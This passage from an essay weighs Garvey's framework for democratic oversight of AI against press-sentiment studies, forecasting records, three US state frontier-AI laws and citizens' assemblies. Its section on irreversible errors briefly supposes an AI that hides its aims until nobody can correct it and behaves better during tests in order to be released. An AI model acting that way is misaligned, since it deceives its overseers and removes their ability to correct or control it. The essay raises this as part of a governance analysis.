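| VADER | −1 to +1 | +0.175 |
| AFINN | no fixed limits for a whole headline | +0.346 |
| TextBlob | −1 to +1 | −0.040 |

Two of the averages are mildly positive and the third is close to neutral. A fourth tool, which could only classify headlines as positive or negative, classified 40 per cent as negative. The researchers also had people read 12,000 of the headlines, and these readers marked 1,284, about one in nine, as likely to cause fear, worry, anxiety or concern.

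The studies by Garvey and Maskal and by Samuel and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. Garvey and Maskal asked about the general tone, while Samuel and colleagues care about the alarming minority of headlines, which they compare to a pinch of cyanide in a bowl of rice. The average can be positive even when a minority of headlines are alarming. If 90 headlines score +0.3 and 10 score −0.9, the average is +0.18.

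They also studied different years. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) compares headlines in ten American and European newspapers in the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. Headlines about AI rose from 273 to 1,409, while positive sentiment fell by 26 per cent and negative sentiment rose by 59 per cent. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, likewise found a cautious tone in three leading American dailies, though articles were more positive when only a tool's developers or sellers discussed it. Garvey and Maskal's result therefore describes earlier press coverage.

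Counting headlines cannot show whether the fear is unreasonable. Samuel and colleagues start from the view that AI in itself is no more dangerous than a mathematics textbook, so they were bound to find alarm excessive. One headline they classed as fearful accurately reported that OpenAI aimed to build AI as smart as humans with Microsoft's money. A reader alarmed by it was reacting to a promise made by experts, and better journalism would not have removed the cause.

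### Promises kept late

Garvey ends his history in 1996, when AI appeared to have a record of failure, and only briefly mentions what came next. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Garvey acknowledges that this fulfilled Simon and Newell's first promise, about 30 years late.

The promise about mathematics is harder to date, because people can disagree about which theorems are important. In 1996 a computer program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, but few people outside the field had heard of it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is well known outside the field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's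 most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

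Simon and Newell had said that a computer would discover the theorem as well as prove it, and this one came from Bernhard Riemann. Still, the proof is far more impressive than their prediction required. They were right about what machines could do, but wrong by decades about when. That delay made the prediction worthless to a funder in 1968, but for someone deciding today whether to dismiss talk of superintelligence as the usual hype, it matters less than the fact that the machines eventually came.

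Recent forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached 100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

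Eighteen months is a short record, Todd was already more bullish than most, and skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting extinction. But anyone who had learned from the earlier booms to discount AI companies' promises would have predicted this period badly.

### Knowing the odds and choosing the risk

Garvey makes two claims about experts that are easy to confuse: that they are bad at predicting what AI will do, and that they have no right to decide which risks other people must bear. Experts' recent record of predictions is evidence against the first claim but is irrelevant to the second.

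A surgeon usually knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. The surgeon's expertise can't determine how much pain or danger a longer life is worth to someone else. Similarly, an AI company might predict exactly how many jobs a new system will destroy, or the chance that it will escape control, but that wouldn't give the company the right to impose those outcomes on the people affected, most of whom never agreed to them.

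The Fifth Generation episode supports this second claim better than the first. Feigenbaum had advised on the Japanese project and spoken at its launch, so he was familiar with it. He may have believed his warning, but he also stood to gain if the danger was described in a particular way, and American officials relied on people like him to describe it. Better forecasting would not have removed that conflict of interest.

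Whoever makes the decision still needs accurate forecasts. A public that expects slow progress, as the public did in Todd's comparison, may see no hurry to regulate and later find that the important choices have already been made. Public deliberation would therefore need experts to estimate the probabilities, and some protection against experts who profit from their estimates.

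## What would Garvey put in place of expert control?

When Microsoft, Google and IBM promised to democratize AI, they meant putting code libraries and other developer tools online for free. In the 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, Garvey called this economic democratization, which gives people access to a product. He wanted political democratization, "something more like popular control". Someone with free access to a model can use it and build on it, but has no say in whether the company trains the next one.

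Public control and open access can also conflict. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a public with real control over AI might vote to restrict access.

Garvey told Stanford HAI that popular control was not mob rule and that prudence was a key part of it. He defended it partly by its results. He argued that people interacting in groups can reach more intelligent decisions than the alternatives, and that more intelligent machines will need more intelligent democracies to govern them. His method for achieving this is Intelligent Trial and Error (ITE), the framework he took from his adviser, Edward Woodhouse.

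### Where the framework comes from

ITE grew out of a puzzle. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States, despite close calls and many warnings. They expected to find that regulators had botched the job. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, they concluded that regulators had followed a fairly sensible process without quite knowing it. They identified five strategies:

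- protect against the worst consequences of an error
- err on the side of caution
- test for dangers in advance
- learn from experience
- set priorities, because nobody can study every risk at once

Their best example is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that an altered microbe would escape and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers worked with weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory and ran worst-case experiments to see whether the dangers were real. As the results came in, the regulators dropped all the bans and most of the containment rules.

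Nuclear regulators assumed that operators and designers would make mistakes, so they required wide safety margins, backup systems and a containment building. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island revealed poor management as well as errors in design, maintenance and operation. Even so, people living within fifty miles received an average radiation dose of less than 1 per cent of what they receive each year from natural sources.

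These successes are good evidence for caution but provide little evidence about democracy. Scientists and officials ran both systems. Morone and Woodhouse note that many people thought the Atomic Energy Commission had too little outside scrutiny, and they leave out the politics of each controversy. Garvey draws on Woodhouse's later work to add public deliberation and shared decision making to ITE, and the record of averted catastrophes does little to support those additions.

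Their history of pesticides is more helpful to Garvey. In late 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples, and British newspapers published nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials about it. When the British government threatened an embargo, American shippers cut the arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit sold in America stayed more contaminated, because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress. In this case, pressure from the people at risk reduced the arsenic on their fruit, which American regulators had not done.

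### Twenty questions

Garvey's five strategies are different from the original five. In *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, he attaches four questions to each, paraphrased here:

| Strategy | Questions |
|---|---|
| Public deliberation | (1) Did it start early in development? (2) Does it cover as wide a range of concerns as possible? (3) How well informed are the participants? (4) Is it deep and recurring, or short and superficial? |
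| Democratic decision making | (5) Do all significant stakeholders have representatives? (6) Is the process highly transparent? (7) Do advocates or critics bear the burden of proof? (8) Do several groups share the authority to decide? |
| Prudence | (9) Are there strict precautions from the start, such as containment? (10) Are there extra precautions for worst cases and unknown dangers? (11) Do developers scale up gradually? (12) How easily can they recall, change or stop the technology? |
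| Preparation for learning from experience | (13) How strict is testing before release? (14) Do groups with different interests monitor the technology, with enough money to do it well? (15) What means exist for correcting errors? (16) How strong are the incentives to correct them? |
| Appropriate expertise | (17) What counteracts innovators' conflicts of interest? (18) Do any studies address how organisations could learn better? (19) How much expert advice do disadvantaged groups receive? (20) How many skilled communicators can reach the wider public? |

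Garvey would keep experts. Under Question 19, disadvantaged groups would have their own experts, much as a defendant has a lawyer. He also accepts some hierarchy, because deciding everything collectively can take a lot of time.

An evaluator gives each question 1 to 5 points, adds them up and divides by 100:

*grade = (sum of the twenty scores) ÷ 100*

The lowest possible total is 20 points, so even the worst technology gets 20 per cent. A high total can also hide a fatal weakness. A technology that scores 5 on sixteen questions but 1 on all four about prudence gets 84 per cent (16 × 5 + 4 × 1), even though nobody can contain it or switch it off. If it scores 1 only on question 10, about worst cases, and 5 on the rest, it gets 96 per cent.

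A simple remedy is to report a separate score for each of the five strategies and pay most attention to the lowest. The technology in the first example would then get 20 per cent for prudence. The scores also depend on judgement, because Garvey's abstract doesn't define what earns a 3 or a 4. An evaluator who scores every question one point higher raises the grade by 20 percentage points. The questions are more useful as a checklist than as a way to calculate a grade.

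### What stood in the way

Garvey reported no scores for AI in the abstract, but his preliminary evaluation found four barriers:

1. People describe AI's path as fixed, which reduces public debate to being for or against it.
2. Armies and companies make decisions from the top down and in secret, and only technical experts and executives take part.
3. Development is so fast that developers have little incentive to take strict precautions, and organisations have no time to respond to unintended effects.
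4. The industry was setting up groups to govern itself, such as the Partnership on AI, and it was doubtful that these could deal with conflicts of interest.

Garvey thought that changing how people make decisions might do more good than codes of ethics or laws restricting particular technologies. He left open whether AI differed enough from earlier technologies to require changing the framework.

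In the interview, he made more concrete proposals. He wanted funding for AI research on poor people's problems, and he wanted the public to help decide what AI is needed and where. He also wanted developers to pursue the public good even at the expense of profit, experts to educate the public honestly about the risks, and governments to slow innovation so that social institutions could keep up.

Garvey addressed these proposals to "thought leaders" at Stanford and elsewhere, which is odd for a critic of elite control. A university can fund research on poor people's problems, but it can't make a company slow down, and Garvey doesn't say who would. He describes what a more democratic AI policy would do but says little about how the public would gain the power to adopt it.

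### How three state laws compare

Since Garvey wrote his critique, three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models. The laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish safety staff for reporting dangers. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch".

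New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up a dedicated office. Large developers pay for the office and must tell the state who owns them. Legislators dropped an early requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

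Illinois kept audits in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, making it the first state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

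The table applies seven of Garvey's questions to the three laws. The scores are illustrative and are not Garvey's.

| Question | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Stakeholders represented | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Transparency | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 7. Burden of proof on advocates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8. Shared authority to decide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14. Monitoring | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 16. Incentives to correct errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
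| 17. Conflicts of interest | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The three states differ in how closely they watch developers, but all of them leave the company to write its own framework, judge its own models and choose when to release them. The company can't release a large model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments, but no official has to approve the release. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, which gives it a reason to promise little in it.

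Morone and Woodhouse describe two extremes for the burden of proof: a new activity can be presumed dangerous until its advocates prove it safe, roughly how regulators treated recombinant DNA in the mid-1970s, or presumed safe until someone proves it dangerous. The state laws are much closer to the second. Developers have to disclose evidence, but the state must go to court to punish a violation. The maximum fine for a first violation is a million dollars, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

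Transparency is also limited, because developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. Illinois improves on this by giving auditors the unredacted documents, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

California's law does give other groups a role in one body, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three seats go to labour organisations and three to public-interest groups. The consortium starts work only if the state budget funds it, and it dissolves once it has submitted its report. Its purpose is to widen access to computing power, which is the economic kind of democratization.

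The laws also cover only part of what worried Garvey. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping control. Discrimination and lost jobs fall outside this definition.

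### When the first error is the last

According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well when errors are bearable and people learn of them fairly quickly and clearly. Bostrom's scenario meets neither condition, because the system hides its aims until nobody can correct it.

This is the hardest objection to ITE. Garvey doesn't answer it in the abstracts or the interview, but the framework suggests a reply. Morone and Woodhouse advised regulators to make errors survivable before proceeding by trial and error, as the National Institutes of Health did with recombinant DNA. For AI, developers would keep a new system isolated, test it under the worst conditions they could devise, and give it more freedom only as the results justified it. Questions 9 to 13 cover most of these steps.

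The reply works for systems that people can still contain. When a weaker system fails a test, the failure can reveal a dangerous tendency while there is time to fix it, and Bostrom's argument does not make such evidence worthless.

It is much less convincing for a superintelligence. Morone and Woodhouse explain that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their cases because its risks were unusually easy to contain and test. Nuclear power was harder because, as reactors grew, regulators could no longer be sure that a containment building would hold, so they had to concentrate on preventing accidents. AI adds a difficulty that neither technology had, since an AI could behave better during a test in order to be released.

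Scaling up gradually also carries a risk at every step. If developers reach superintelligence in 20 steps and each has a 1 per cent chance of an error that nobody can reverse, the chance of getting through them all is

*0.99^20 ≈ 0.82*

That is better than a single leap with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, but an 18 per cent chance of extinction would still be intolerable. Small steps help only if people learn enough from each one to make the next much safer.

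If they can't, ITE still offers the option of prohibition, which Morone and Woodhouse count as the safest and most expensive alternative to containment. Someone who accepts both ITE and Bostrom's premises should therefore refuse to build a superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can contain it. This position is close to the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Judging that evidence would require the technical safety research that Garvey called insufficient. He was right that such research can't be used to determine who should take the risk, but a cautious public would need it to know when to allow a superintelligence to be built.

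### Speed and rival countries

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a tension between knowing enough about a technology's risks and having enough power to control them. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but don't know what will go wrong. By the time they know, companies have invested heavily in it and customers depend on it. Fast development makes this worse by shortening the period when governments have both some knowledge and some control.

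Garvey's slower pace would lengthen that period and delay benefits such as new medicines. The people who lose most from the delay may be poor or ill. Their losses would remain even if a vote settled how to weigh them against the risks.

A country that slows down alone may fall behind, and none of Garvey's twenty questions concerns what happens if a rival ignores them. Morone and Woodhouse saw the same difficulty with protecting the ozone layer, and they thought the necessary international cooperation was unlikely. The United States had banned most aerosol sprays that used fluorocarbons, but few countries followed, and worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals returned to their earlier peak.

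They were too pessimistic. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and nearly every country later phased out the worst of these chemicals. But manufacturers had found substitutes, so countries gave up little by agreeing. A country that gave up its most capable AI might lose a military and economic advantage and have no substitute. The ozone agreement shows that rivals can cooperate on a global danger, but cooperating on AI is much harder.

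### Can the public decide well?

Garvey appeals to the wisdom of crowds, but averaging many opinions cancels out errors only when people are wrong in different directions. If most people underestimate AI in the same way, asking more people won't help.

Citizens' assemblies try to solve this by giving a small, randomly selected group time to learn before it decides. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, 78 people met on eight days between April and June 2026 to discuss AI in public services. *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports that the organisers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over, and 376 applied. The organisers chose members to match the population in age, gender, origin, education and size of home town.

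Eight days is enough to learn a good deal about a chatbot for people who need care, which was one of the assembly's recommendations. But only 7.5 per cent of those invited applied, which weakens the selection, because people who volunteer for eight days of meetings probably differ from their neighbours in ways that matching by age and education can't correct. The recommendations are also only advisory, and they have had little time to change a law or a budget because the assembly finished only in June.

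Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to measure how much power such a process has. Like Garvey, they distinguish democratic control from open access. Their scale has six levels:

- **Level 0:** a company or government decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the public gives advice.
- **Level 2:** the public's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
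- **Level 3:** the decision is binding.
- **Level 4:** set conditions, such as the release of a new model, automatically trigger a binding process.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

The German assembly was at level 1. An experiment by Anthropic was arguably at the same level. The company had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow, then trained a research model on the results. Ovadya and colleagues report, however, that Anthropic used only one of the resulting principles to train a model it released.

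They also warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a binding decision by uninformed or unrepresentative participants could make a mistake hard to reverse. This creates some difficulty for Garvey's proposal, because popular control needs binding power, but the assemblies held so far have mostly advised on modest questions. In spring 2026, for example, 29 residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent about 40 hours considering how their county government should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. No one yet knows whether a similar group could decide well on releasing a frontier model.

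The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI in Britain. It could build knowledge over several years and return to a question as the technology changed, which is the deep and recurring deliberation Garvey asked for. For the public to have control in Garvey's sense, Parliament would have to commit in advance to acting on some of the assembly's decisions, including ones that ministers or AI companies disliked.
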